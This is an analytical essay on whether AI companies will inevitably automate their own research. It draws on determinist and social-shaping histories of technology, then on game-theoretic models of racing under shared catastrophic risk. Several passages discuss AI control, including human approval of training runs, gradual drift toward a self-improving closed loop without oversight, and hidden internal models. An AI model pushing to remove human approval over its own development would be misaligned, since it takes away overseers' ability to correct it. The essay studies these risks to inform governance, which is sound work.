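### Mechanize's case for AI

The founders of Mechanize, a start-up that wants to speed up the automation of work, make the most uncompromising recent version of the argument in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They write that the "tech tree", a strategy-game term for a chart of which inventions unlock which, is "discovered, not forged". They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley. In their view, barriers can only delay its arrival at the valley floor.

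Their examples of simultaneous invention include the modern aluminium smelting process, which Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult discovered on opposite sides of the Atlantic in 1886, and the jet engine, which Frank Whittle and Hans von Ohain each first ran in the spring of 1937. They also quote Merton's view that multiple discovery is the dominant pattern, but not his later warning about conditions.

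Barnett and colleagues also cite evidence from isolated societies. When Hernán Cortés reached the Aztecs in 1519, their civilisation had developed separately from his for more than 10,000 years. Yet both had irrigated agriculture, cities on rectangular grids, currency, the concept of zero, tax bureaucracies and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that a problem societies face often has only one efficient solution.

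This evidence is in one respect better than a list of rival inventors, because the Aztecs and Spaniards could not have learned from the same sources. It supports the idea that societies with similar needs tend to find similar broad solutions, but we can learn little from it about particular technologies or timing. The Spaniards arrived in ocean-going ships with steel weapons, and the Aztecs had neither. Mesoamerican craftsmen knew about wheels for centuries and put them on small clay figures, but there is no good evidence that anyone there used wheeled carts. They probably didn't have enough reason to, because they had no suitable animals to pull them.

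Barnett and colleagues infer from the revenue of the chip company NVIDIA that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 only two years later, in 2022. But this is a single case, chosen from technologies that people did build. The chips also existed in such numbers because customers were buying them, so this prerequisite for GPT-4 was itself the result of decisions about what to fund.

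The essay's broader conclusion is that AI will replace workers completely rather than just assist them. In its example, a person with a better vacuum cleaner still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody present. The same reasoning applies to AI research, where requiring a human decision limits how much work the agents can do.

By this point, however, the argument has little to do with the tech tree. Barnett and colleagues accept that countries have restricted nuclear power and that nobody has developed human cloning. They reply that nuclear power has good substitutes and that cloning would take decades to give anyone an advantage. They conclude that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages". This claim is about competition, and it could be true or false whether or not technology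 develops in a fixed order.

The authors have a commercial interest in their conclusion, and they end by inviting software engineers to join them and "help accelerate the inevitable". This is a reason to check which examples they chose, though it doesn't make them wrong.

### The replies

A reply on the forum LessWrong objected that a few people and moments have enormous effects on history. According to another post there, *Human agency at stake*, the reply accepts that technologies depend on one another but holds that their outcomes diverge. Its most dramatic example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming American missiles to be a false alarm and didn't report an attack. If he had reported one, a nuclear war might have followed.

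Petrov's decision shows that one person can matter a great deal, but it is an odd counterexample to a claim about invention. At most, it shows that technological development depends on civilisation surviving, which few determinists would deny. The reply's examples from technology are more relevant. China had movable type centuries before Gutenberg, but it had a much greater effect in Europe, partly because a Latin alphabet needs far fewer pieces of type than Chinese characters do. The United States has struggled to build high-speed rail. Both cases show that society affects where a technology spreads. They are weaker evidence against the claim that someone, somewhere, will build it, since other countries do have high-speed trains.

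Jan Kulveit, also writing on LessWrong, granted that humanity is not very coordinated at present, but argued that the essay leaves out the possibility that it could become so. He thought a civilisation able to act on its intentions could choose which technologies to develop and in what order. The Cosmos Institute similarly called the belief in inevitability closer to faith than to law, arguing that people have steered technology before.

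Kulveit gives no evidence here that such coordination is coming, and Barnett and colleagues could reply that past attempts mostly failed. But to answer his objection, they would need to show that those attempts failed for reasons other than weak institutions, or that institutions will stay weak.

### Is automated AI research a next step?

AI research done by AI under human direction fits the determinist pattern well. It did not need a separate project, because companies were already building coding agents that programmers would pay for, and an agent that can find a bug in a shopping website can often find one in a training script too. A company would have trouble building the first ability without the second. OpenAI and Anthropic also reached similar stages within months of each other, as determinists would expect, though this could also be because they read the same research and compete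 for the same staff.

Smaller groups can also carry out parts of the process. In August 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described SPADE, a system built by researchers at several American universities, including Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. In SPADE, a language model helps create game-like environments and then improves by training in them. Clark (2026) called this a crude form of recursive self-improvement. SPADE automates one part of training, and people still designed the system and decided to run it. But it suggests that if one frontier company gave up this kind of work, others would continue it.

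The closed loop fits the pattern less well. Agents still have poor judgement on open-ended research, and better coding tools may or may not fix that. Somebody also has to decide that no person needs to approve the next run, and a company could have every necessary method and still require approval. Removing that requirement is a choice rather than a technical discovery like Hall and Héroult's method for smelting aluminium.

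A determinist could answer that nobody will need to make that decision all at once. Suppose a manager has to approve each training run the agents propose. At first she reads every proposal carefully and rejects one in five. As the agents improve, she rejects one in a hundred and starts to skim. Eventually the company lets small runs start automatically and raises the size limit every few months. No single change looks like the decision to build a closed loop, but the company ends up with one. Such drift seems to me a more plausible route to a closed loop than a sudden discovery.

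Drift still depends on decisions, even if each one is small. The company could keep the limit where it is, or check how often its managers reject proposals and treat a rate near zero as a warning. Whether it does so will depend on what the delay costs and what its rivals are doing. Even if technologies are invented in a fixed order, that order does not determine either factor.

The number of groups able to try also matters, because simultaneous invention is common when many groups work on the same problem. A university team can experiment with a self-improvement loop on a small model, but only a handful of companies can afford one at the frontier. Unless costs fall a long way, frontier work will remain closer to Merton's case of a problem with very few people working on it.

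## How society shapes which technologies are built

Historians who follow a technology month by month usually find people arguing about what it is for, rather than a fixed course. In the 1980s, such studies grew into a family of views called social shaping, which hold that social choices and interests decide which technologies people develop and in what form. The best-known example is the bicycle.

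### The bicycle

In the 1870s the standard bicycle was the Ordinary, or penny-farthing, with pedals fixed to a front wheel as high as the rider's chest. A bigger wheel went further with each turn of the pedals, but a stone in the road could throw the rider over the handlebars. By the late 1890s most cyclists rode a low machine with two equal wheels, a chain and air-filled tyres. Pinch and Bijker (1984) argued in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* that this change looks like simple progress from a bad design to a good one only to someone who starts from the winning design and works backwards. At the time many designs competed, including the Star, the Facile and the Kangaroo, and people disagreed about which problems a bicycle should solve.

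Pinch and Bijker first identify the "relevant social groups", whose members attach the same meaning to the bicycle. Athletic young men rode the high-wheeled Ordinary for sport. By convention, women rode tricycles instead. In 1885 a magazine columnist told a young lady that cycling was not in itself sinful, and might be excusable if it was her only way to get to church on a Sunday. Some groups never rode at all, such as the anti-cyclists who threw stones and pushed sticks into the wheels.

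Different groups could see the same object differently, which Pinch and Bijker call interpretive flexibility. John Boyd Dunlop, who invented the air tyre, saw it as a cure for vibration. Most engineers thought it was a monstrosity, and messenger boys laughed at the "sausage tyre". Sporting cyclists saw no need for it because they did not consider vibration a problem.

Such disputes end in "closure", when the groups come to see the problem as solved, whether or not it is. Rhetoric can help bring this about. The makers of the Facile bicycle advertised "almost absolute safety", although its rider still sat high up and far forward. Closure can also come when a technology is accepted as the solution to a different problem, as when the air tyre came to be seen as a way to go fast. When someone first raced on air tyres, the crowd laughed until the bicycle outpaced all its rivals. Handicappers soon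 had to give high-wheelers a considerable start, and before long no serious racer used anything but air tyres.

Pinch and Bijker point out that nothing made speed on a track the right test of a bicycle. People chose that test, but physics made the air tyre faster, and no argument could have made a solid tyre win. Closure can also be reversed. *The Social Construction of Mountain Bikes*, by Paul Rosen (1993), applies the method to a later design, which began when Californian riders in the 1970s rebuilt old bicycles to race down hillsides.

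Automated AI research also means different things to different groups. A researcher may see it as a way to avoid tedious coding, an investor as a lead over rivals, and a safety tester as the point at which people lose track of what a model is learning. Either kind of closure could end the argument. A company could announce that a person approves every training run, even if that person only skims the proposals. Or it could present AI research agents as a way to repair faults in models. People who dislike faster AI may welcome agents for that purpose, and those agents would probably be useful for much other AI research too.

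### Path dependence and the keyboard

Once a design is widely used, people may stay with it even if a better one appears. The economist Paul David made the classic case for this "path dependence" in a 1985 article on the QWERTY keyboard. In his account, the inventor Christopher Latham Sholes arranged the letters in the 1870s partly to stop the typewriter's metal arms from jamming. Later machines jammed less easily, but by then typists had learned QWERTY, so offices bought QWERTY machines, which led new typists to learn it too. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. Hardly anyone switched to it, although in US Navy tests that David cited, it repaid the cost of retraining within about ten days.

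Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this evidence in 1990. They argued that the Navy tests had poor controls and that Dvorak himself, then a naval officer, may have been involved in them. In a US government trial in 1956, typists needed more than 100 hours of retraining to type as fast on Dvorak's layout as they had on QWERTY. They then improved less than colleagues who had extra practice on QWERTY. Even if Dvorak's layout were 5% faster, a typist would need roughly 2,000 hours of typing to recover 100 hours of retraining, so many typists would be sensible to keep using QWERTY. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who heads frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that many claims of path dependence in technology are probably overstated.

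The keyboard is therefore good evidence that early choices last, but weak evidence that societies get stuck with bad technology. If a company builds its tests and computing schedules around agents that never wait for anyone, requiring human approval again later will be hard. Keeping that approval will be easier if the company designs for it from the start. AI would be doing AI research in either case, just as offices would have had typewriters with either keyboard.

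### Momentum

The American historian Thomas Hughes compared how Chicago, Berlin and London adopted electric power. The physics was the same in each city, but Chicago came to rely on one large company, while London, where Parliament and local councils guarded their powers, had about 65 small ones in 1913. London's companies used ten different frequencies. According to *Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020), Hughes thought that social pressures and what the technical material allows together shape how a technology develops.

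Hughes also noticed that systems become harder to steer as they grow, which he called technological momentum. Owners want to earn back what they paid for the machines, engineers have built careers on them, and customers rely on them. *Momentum* adds that large systems tend to absorb whatever might disturb them, as when a company buys its smaller suppliers. Expanding may also have technical advantages. Power companies, for instance, run more efficiently if they serve a wide area where demand peaks at different hours.

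One of Hughes's early examples was the German chemical company BASF. It learned to make ammonia at high pressure, and during the First World War it built huge plants to supply the explosives industry. After the war demand fell, so BASF looked for other uses for its plants and its specialists in high-pressure chemistry. It made methanol and then, as part of the combine IG Farben, petrol from coal. By the early 1930s this petrol could not compete with cheap oil, and in 1933 IG Farben obtained a price guarantee from the new Nazi government.

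Frontier AI already has a lot of momentum. Companies that have paid for data centres want to keep them busy, and agents that run experiments all night can help. A closed loop has much less momentum because no customers or careers depend on one yet. If Hughes is right, refusing a closed loop would be easier now than after a company has run one for five years.

### Trends that last because people expect them to

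Over about three decades, the errors of American long-range nuclear missiles fell from a couple of miles to roughly a hundred metres. In *Inventing Accuracy*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (1990) traced this improvement to laboratories that promoted accuracy and to officers who wanted to destroy enemy missile silos, whereas many people took it for natural progress. The US Navy at first cared less about accuracy because it saw its submarine missiles mainly as a threat to cities. Makers of related instruments for airliners concentrated on reliability and cost once the instruments were accurate enough.

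MacKenzie concluded that a technical trend persists partly because people expect it to. Each laboratory assumed that its rivals would achieve greater accuracy, so it asked for money to get there first. The money then paid for the improvement that everyone had predicted. No amount of funding will produce a perpetual-motion machine, but where several directions are physically possible, shared expectations can determine which one engineers pursue.

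Expectations can shape which technologies are built even when they are wrong. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that an atomic bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested. The letter helped lead to the Manhattan Project, which aimed to build the bomb before Germany did. Technology and Society points out that Germany never mounted a sustained effort to build one.

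The makers of airliner instruments decided that their instruments performed well enough and worked on making them more reliable, which airlines had an obvious reason to ask for. AI companies could similarly decide that their research agents are fast enough and spend the next budget on making the agents' work easier to check, but it is less clear which of their customers would ask for slower research.

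### Philosophies of history

If expectations steer investment, their origins matter. Fisher and Severini argue that people disagree about AI's future mainly because they hold different philosophies of history, and only secondarily because of facts about the technology. They identify three underlying questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, what time span is sensible for forecasts, and whether innovations will outpace bottlenecks.

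Their clearest example is a long dispute between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used. Kurzweil believes technological progress as a whole is exponential, while Modis thinks it follows an S-curve and will level off. The early data cannot settle this, because a quantity that follows the S-curve *K* / (1 + e^(−*rt*)) grows almost exponentially while it is far below its ceiling *K*. At 5% of the ceiling, the matching exponential is only about 5% higher, but at half the ceiling it is twice as high. Choosing the S-curve doesn't guarantee a good forecast either. In 2005 Modis estimated that internet use would level off at around 72%, and Fisher and Severini put the American figure at about 92%.

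These arguments are persuasive about forecasts that cover centuries, but some of the disagreement is now about things people can measure. In January 2025, Fisher and Severini cited the economist Daron Acemoglu's argument that learning from humans will not lead to better-than-human performance. Agents have since beaten researchers' best proposals for repairing faults in small models, though under conditions that favoured the agents. People can also test whether agents get better at open-ended research next year, and a philosophy of history is little help in predicting the result.

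### Uninventing the bomb

In 1995 MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that nuclear weapons could be a partial exception to the common view that technologies cannot be uninvented. They relied on the difference between explicit and tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes definitions of both. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, and so copied in documents or computer files. Tacit knowledge, usually illustrated by riding a bicycle, has not been formulated and perhaps cannot be, so it cannot be passed on by impersonal means alone.

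MacKenzie and Spinardi described some of their evidence in The Independent. The physicists of the Manhattan Project expected the hard part to be producing plutonium or enriched uranium. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that would design the bomb, because he thought the job would be too easy. Los Alamos eventually needed several thousand staff, many of whom worked on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated. Later programmes were also slow. Although spies gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American bomb, it did not test a copy until 1949. However, much of that time went into producing plutonium.

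If countries stopped designing and testing these weapons, the people with the tacit knowledge would eventually retire. Their successors would then have to reinvent part of the technology, though this would be easier than inventing it the first time because they would have the documents and would know that a bomb works.

The United States later lost some of this knowledge by accident. It stopped making Fogbank, a classified warhead material, in 1989. When it tried to resume production in the 2000s, the new material did not come out right, and it took years to recover the technique. Investigators found that the old process had depended on an impurity whose importance the original workers had not understood, and that modern methods removed it.

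The main counterexample is the Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, which Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes. An American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified information, and they produced a credible design. But they never had to build it, and much of the difficulty at Los Alamos was in turning physics into a working device. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with dismantling its materials and institutions and changing what the weapons mean to people.

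### When know-how is a file

An AI model's skills can be copied in a file even if nobody can put them into words, contrary to what the definition of tacit knowledge assumes. Whatever a model has learned about debugging a training run is stored in its weights. Nobody can read the weights as a set of instructions, but anyone who has the file and enough chips can run a thousand copies of the model. By comparison, a veteran engineer may need years to train one successor.

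How much this matters depends on which skills the models have. Agents can already do much of the engineering, but they still lack research judgement, which senior researchers teach largely by working alongside junior ones. Companies can train models on records of researchers' decisions, but the records may leave out the reasons. Some of the skill in making advanced chips is even harder to record, because it depends on handling particular machines and materials.

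Tacit knowledge still slows down a newcomer who starts from published papers, but it offers little protection against someone who obtains a model's weights. A thief who steals a capable research model gets much of the skill along with it, whereas a spy who stole a bomb design got only the instructions. Protection therefore depends more on securing the weights and controlling access to chips.

AI could make uninvention easier in one respect. Today thousands of people know how to train a frontier model. If AI agents did nearly all of this work for ten years, many of those people would retire or lose practice, and much of the know-how might exist only in the files of a few companies. Deleting those files would then set the field back a long way. This would work only if nobody had leaked a copy, and the companies would have to destroy files their business depended on.

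### Two objections

Langdon Winner, who studied the idea of technology out of control, severely criticized the constructivists. In a 1993 article, he complained that they explain how a technology arose but show little interest in what it then does to people. He also asked who decides which social groups are relevant. Researchers who look for groups that influenced a design may overlook groups that never had a chance to influence it, as well as options that powerful people kept off the agenda.

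Pinch and Bijker's study of the bicycle included women and anti-cyclists, so their method doesn't have to ignore outsiders. But describing what these groups thought doesn't explain why they had so little influence. Klein and Kleinman (2002), in *The Social Construction of Technology*, tried to fill this gap with ideas from organisational sociology and political economy. The gap is serious for AI. It would be misleading to say that "society" decides whether agents may start a training run without approval, because managers at a handful of companies make that decision and most of the people who would live with the results have no say.

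The other, more damaging objection to the case against inevitability is that showing people could have built a different bicycle doesn't show they could have done without bicycles. Londoners, for example, had electricity even though the supply was a mess. Most of these studies also leave out technologies that nobody built, as do the lists of simultaneous inventions.

One reply is that whether a technology survives depends on how broadly one defines it. The bicycle survived, but the penny-farthing almost disappeared. The closed loop might disappear in the same way, with AI still doing most AI research under human direction. People can also abandon an idea without forgetting it. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* gives the example of Project Orion, a plan to propel a rocket with nuclear explosions, on which physicists spent years. However, racing cyclists gave up the penny-farthing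 for something faster, while a company that gave up the closed loop might have to accept something slower.

### Right at different scales

Dafoe began his doctorate at Cornell, in a department known for constructivist work, where he learned that nobody seriously defended technological determinism. He came to think that each side was right at a different scale. Constructivists study particular decisions and find rival visions and dead ends, while determinists study whole societies over long periods and find patterns that no one seems to have chosen. For example, archaeologists generally find simpler societies as they dig deeper, and Germany and Japan returned to their earlier growth paths within a decade of their devastation in the Second World War.

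Dafoe explains the difference by arguing that a system can counteract individual efforts. If one company stops automating its research, some of its customers and staff may move to a rival, and the total amount of automated research may hardly change. The air tyre illustrates both scales. People chose to race bicycles and admire speed, and they could have cared about something else. But once they had made those choices, even racers who hated the tyre had to adopt it or lose.

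Across the whole world over many decades, it would be surprising if machines never took over most of the work of designing machines, since so many separate steps in that direction are useful. Within a single company over a few months, identifiable people decide how large a run AI agents may start and who can stop it. It is harder to judge whether self-improving AI is inevitable at the scale in between, across the whole industry over the next five or ten years.

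Large-scale patterns are most reliable when many independent actors produce them, but only a few actors develop frontier AI. For now, a single board or government could therefore change the outcome worldwide, whereas no single bicycle maker had that much influence over the bicycle.

Even when there are few actors, competition can limit each one's choices. In Dafoe's view, technology only opens a door, and military and economic competition "forces us through". Racing cyclists had little choice but to adopt air tyres once their rivals had them. How much choice an AI company has depends on what it would lose by automating its research more slowly than its rivals.

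## Whether competition forces companies to automate AI research

According to Dafoe's theory, which he calls military-economic adaptationism, companies and countries can choose any technology, but those that refuse a useful one lose ground to those that adopt it, until most of the survivors are adopters. For example, if steamships carried cargo at half the cost of sailing ships, and five of ten shipping firms kept sailing ships because their owners loved them, customers would gradually move to the other five. After twenty years, nearly every ship would run on steam.

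Competition forces firms to adopt a technology only if losing ground to rivals threatens their survival. A rich man who sails for pleasure has no need to switch to steam. The technology's advantage also has to be large, because a 1% saving could easily matter less than a good captain. Rivals must also be able to copy the technology, since otherwise it spreads only as fast as its owner takes over their business. Even under these conditions, competition takes time to eliminate firms that don't adopt the technology, and a firm with enough savings to last several years can hold out while circumstances change.

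### The profit argument

People who think AI companies have no choice about automating their research usually reason along these lines:

1. Automated research gives a company a decisive lead.
2. A company that abstains loses customers, staff and capital.
3. At least one rival will not abstain.
4. So every company that wants to survive will automate its research.

Automation clearly helps, but OpenAI and Anthropic reached similar stages of it within months of each other, so neither has gained a decisive lead from it so far. Whether it ever gives one depends largely on whether the gains compound. Suppose one company makes one month of progress every month. If automation makes its rival a steady one and a half times as fast, the rival will be a year ahead after two years. If the rival instead starts at the same speed but gets 10% faster every month, because each model speeds up work on the next,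 it will be more than five years ahead after the same two years. But if a chip shortage limits the rival to twice the first company's speed, its lead will be about 19 months.

How much a company loses by abstaining depends on which uses of AI it refuses. If Anthropic's staff are even half right that they produce four times as much with AI, a company that banned AI from its research would soon fall behind. A company that refused only the closed loop would lose much less at first. Suppose that each new generation takes 90 days to build and that people then review it for two days before work on the next one begins. A rival that skipped the review would gain about eight days a year, which customers would hardly notice. If a generation took only ten days to build, skipping the same review would gain two months a year. The competitive pressure to drop human approval is therefore strongest when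 the process is fastest, which is also when people have the most trouble following it.

Some evidence suggests that slowing down costs money. Martin notes that AI stocks fell in September after the leading companies called for a slower pace, while Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to go public. But investors were reacting to the idea of every company slowing down, so the fall doesn't show that they would move their money from a cautious company to a reckless one. It is a bigger problem for Amodei's argument that companies could slow down together without sacrificing commercial advantage, because they might keep their relative positions and still all become less valuable.

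A company can also lose staff by racing. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic because he thought both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. One resignation is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that talented people always move to the fastest company.

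The premise that some rival will go ahead looks strong if it only requires somebody to be willing, since Conitzer lists several start-ups working on recursive self-improvement, including one called Recursive. But a willing rival may not be able to do it at the frontier. When Conitzer, as an ordinary user, asked an AI to train a language model from scratch, it did so after a single prompt. The model was poor, which did not surprise him given how little computing power he had.

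Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because they leave out the chance that automated research goes badly wrong. A company might rather come second than risk a disaster in which it would lose everything.

### Two companies and a shared risk

In an illustrative example, two companies each decide whether to race ahead with automated research or hold back. Before accounting for the risk of disaster, each company's payoff is 6 if both hold back and 4 if both race, since racing is expensive. If only one races, its payoff is 10 and the other's is 0. A disaster lowers each company's payoff by 40, whichever company causes it.

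In the low-risk case, the chance of disaster is 5% with one racer and 8% with two. In the high-risk case, it is 15% with one and 20% with two. Subtracting the expected cost of disaster gives these payoffs:

| Choices | Low risk | High risk |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 each | 6 each |
| One races, the other holds back | 8 for the racer, −2 for the other | 4 for the racer, −6 for the other |
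| Both race | 0.8 each | −4 each |

When the risk is low, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Racing yields a payoff of 8 instead of 6 if the rival holds back, and 0.8 instead of −2 if the rival races. Both companies therefore race and get 0.8 each, though each would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back does little to solve it because each company gains by breaking the promise.

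When the risk is high, a company does best by copying its rival. If the rival holds back, holding back gives 6 and racing only 4. If the rival races, racing gives −4 and holding back −6. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but any of them can catch a hare alone. Each company wants to hold back as long as the other does, so credible assurance might be enough to prevent a race.

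With the high-risk payoffs, a company should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back, and race if it thinks the chance is lower. Two companies that understand the danger may still race because each expects the other to, and each will then see the other's racing as proof that it was right.

The two companies may also disagree about the risk. If one believes the low figures, it will race whatever the other does. The other may believe the high figures, but once its rival is racing, its best response is still to race. One company's optimism is therefore enough to make both race, and the more pessimistic company might gain more from changing its rival's mind than from working faster.

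The result also depends on how much risk the second racer adds. In the high-risk case, it adds only five percentage points, which lowers a company's payoff by 2, while joining the race raises it by 4. But if each racer had an independent 15% chance of causing a disaster, the total risk with two would be about 28%, and holding back would be better whatever the rival did. Conitzer reaches the same result with different payoffs. If the risks from two projects add up, a large enough risk makes racing irrational even if the rival races. If they don't add up, perhaps because self-improvement is either always fatal or never fatal, the game becomes a stag hunt. He suspects that the truth is somewhere in between.

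In versions of the game where Conitzer sets the risk low compared with the benefits, both players prefer racing together to holding back together. Competition doesn't force an executive who sees AI this way to race, because they would want to go ahead even if every rival promised to stop.

### When companies can respond to each other

Real companies make this decision repeatedly, which can make restraint easier. Suppose the two companies play the low-risk game every year, and if one races, the other races every year from then on. A company that broke a promise to hold back would gain 2 that year and lose 5.2 in every later year. A company that cares about its future would keep the promise, even though a single round is a prisoner's dilemma.

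*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies a more realistic version. Two profit-seeking firms continually choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

For example, suppose that racing, rather than keeping pace with safety, adds 30 percentage points to a firm's annual profit growth and takes 20 from its rival's, so each gains 10 points if both race. Suppose also that the risk is constant whenever capabilities are ahead of safety. If the risk is below about 10% a year, lasting restraint is impossible, because the firms gain more from the extra growth than they lose from the danger. Between 10% and 30%, they may settle into either racing or keeping pace with safety. Above 30%, racing cannot last forever, because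 a firm in the lead would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival never did.

With these invented numbers, firms that cared only about profit would race at a 9% annual risk of disaster. The model ignores harm to people outside the firms, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about such harm would find pacing easier. So we cannot rely on self-interest to make firms cautious enough for the public to accept, but competition doesn't always rule out restraint.

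### Racing to the Precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an older and widely cited paper, models how much safety companies will give up once they are in a race. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the others, where *e* measures the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody.

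In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, so each has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than letting another team win. But the team also becomes *ε* more likely to cause a disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *s* = *μ*/(*en*), so teams choose less safety when there are more of them or more enmity between them. If *μ*/(*en*) is above 1, they choose complete safety.

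Armstrong and colleagues also work out what happens when teams know their own skill, and when everybody knows everybody's. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster if *e* is 1 and *μ* is 2, so that differences in skill can matter up to twice as much as dropping every precaution:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
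| Everybody's skill | 42% | 67% |

In this example, the danger rises with the number of teams and, surprisingly, with how much they know. A leader that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut back on safety, while an uninformed team has to consider that it might win without cutting back. With five uninformed teams, halving the enmity would lower the risk from 60% to 20%.

Adding teams does not always increase the risk. If *μ* is 10 and each team knows only its own skill, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. Only weak teams cut corners in that case, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

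The result about information concerns a different kind of knowledge from Fudenberg and Koh's finding that secrecy makes pacing harder, so the two need not conflict. In the older model, teams choose their level of safety once, so learning that a rival is close can only affect how hard they race. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can see that a rival has broken its promise and respond. An agreement might therefore work best if inspectors could confirm that each company was keeping to the limit without telling its rivals how good its models were.

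The older model also assumes that every team races, so it can be used to study how dangerous a race would be, but not whether a company has to join one. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) come closer to answering that question in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. They find that splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts spending from safety to speed. They also find that above a certain market size, firms race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them.

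### Is it really an arms race?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, argues that people often assume the wrong game when they talk about an AI race. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) starts with an ordinary arms race, in which building weapons costs one unit and the better-armed side takes ten units from the other. Building is always the better choice. Grace then adds a 50% chance that building by either side destroys everything both sides have. Building alone now has an expected value of −1, so each side should hold back if the other does. If destruction were certain, neither side would have any reason to build, even if the other was already building.

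Grace argued in Time that an AI race differs from an ordinary arms race because the AI itself may win, rather than any of the competitors. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could reach the riches by walking carefully, but one person considers sprinting because someone else might.

According to a later essay, *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026), the fact that companies are racing is not evidence that racing is in their interest. In the essay's analogy, several cities may be hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates, but this doesn't show that a city gains by having one, since the horse may be full of enemy soldiers.

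*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) gives the most direct reply. If a rival is going ahead anyway and its AI could ruin everyone, a company faces that ruin whether or not it joins the race. The potential loss is the same either way, so it doesn't affect the decision, and the company races however terrible the disaster would be. In the high-risk example above, if a second racer added no risk, joining would gain a company 4 whether it stood to lose 40 or 40,000 in a disaster.

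The arithmetic is right, but it assumes the rival will race whatever the company does. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that the second to finish gets almost nothing, but acknowledges that mutual restraint can be stable in a model where players choose before the race starts. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If so, a company that joins because "they will do it anyway" helps create its own reason for joining.

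Another reply to Grace is that the people in charge may think the danger is much smaller than 50% and the rewards much larger. They would then believe that they were in a prisoner's dilemma, or that they were better off racing whatever others did. This is a good reason to expect them to race, but it weakens the claim that competition *forces* them to. If their estimate of the danger is wrong, they are making a mistake, and better evidence could change what they do.

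Individual rewards make it harder to correct a mistaken decision to race. Grace notes that whether Meta beats Microsoft may hardly matter to most people but can matter a great deal to researchers and investors hoping for fame or money. An executive who would get a large bonus for winning but bear only an ordinary person's share of the harm might race even when the company should not.

Grace also questions the assumption that a company can only lose by slowing down. In one of her models, a company's rival puts everything into speed. If the company puts everything into safety, it has no chance of finishing first, but half of its safety work also benefits the rival. With the numbers she chose, the company still does best by working on safety, because it values a careful win by the rival more than a careless win of its own. This result holds only if the rival will use the company's safety work.

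### Gradual and hidden progress

Some features of self-improving AI make restraint harder than in these simple games. If gains compound, a company may believe that it will permanently lose the lead if it delays by a few months, so it has little to gain from waiting to see what its rivals do. The threat of future racing is also a weaker deterrent if a company that cheats can get too far ahead for anyone to punish it.

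The work also happens inside companies, where rivals can't see it. A company can release a modest model to customers while using a better one to speed up its own research. When Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between developing a model and revealing it, a company that breaks an agreement can build a larger lead before the others notice. In the middle range of risk, pacing can then last only if the delay is short. Agreements that cover only products on sale would leave out the models that do the most AI research.

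Automation also comes in small, profitable steps, so a company can gradually reach a closed loop without ever making the choice in the two-company game between holding back and racing. This could happen to several companies even if they all agreed that a closed loop is too dangerous.

Conitzer thinks AI companies may keep racing out of habit, although self-improvement has changed the situation. He compares them to two tenants who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Both like candles, and for years they burn tiny ones without any trouble. Then the shops start to sell only huge ones. Each tenant expects the other to keep lighting candles, and if the house is going to burn down anyway, giving them up alone achieves nothing. Yet neither would light a huge candle if they were deciding for the first time. If Conitzer is right, a clear line agreed in advance, such as no new generation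 of AI without human approval, could help by turning many small decisions into one that everybody can recognise.

### Few companies and outside money

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, the historian Niall Ferguson describes the race among AI companies as barely controlled, with only financial and physical constraints (Ferguson, 2026). But those constraints are considerable, because even the few companies able to train frontier models depend on investors for money and on a few suppliers for chips.

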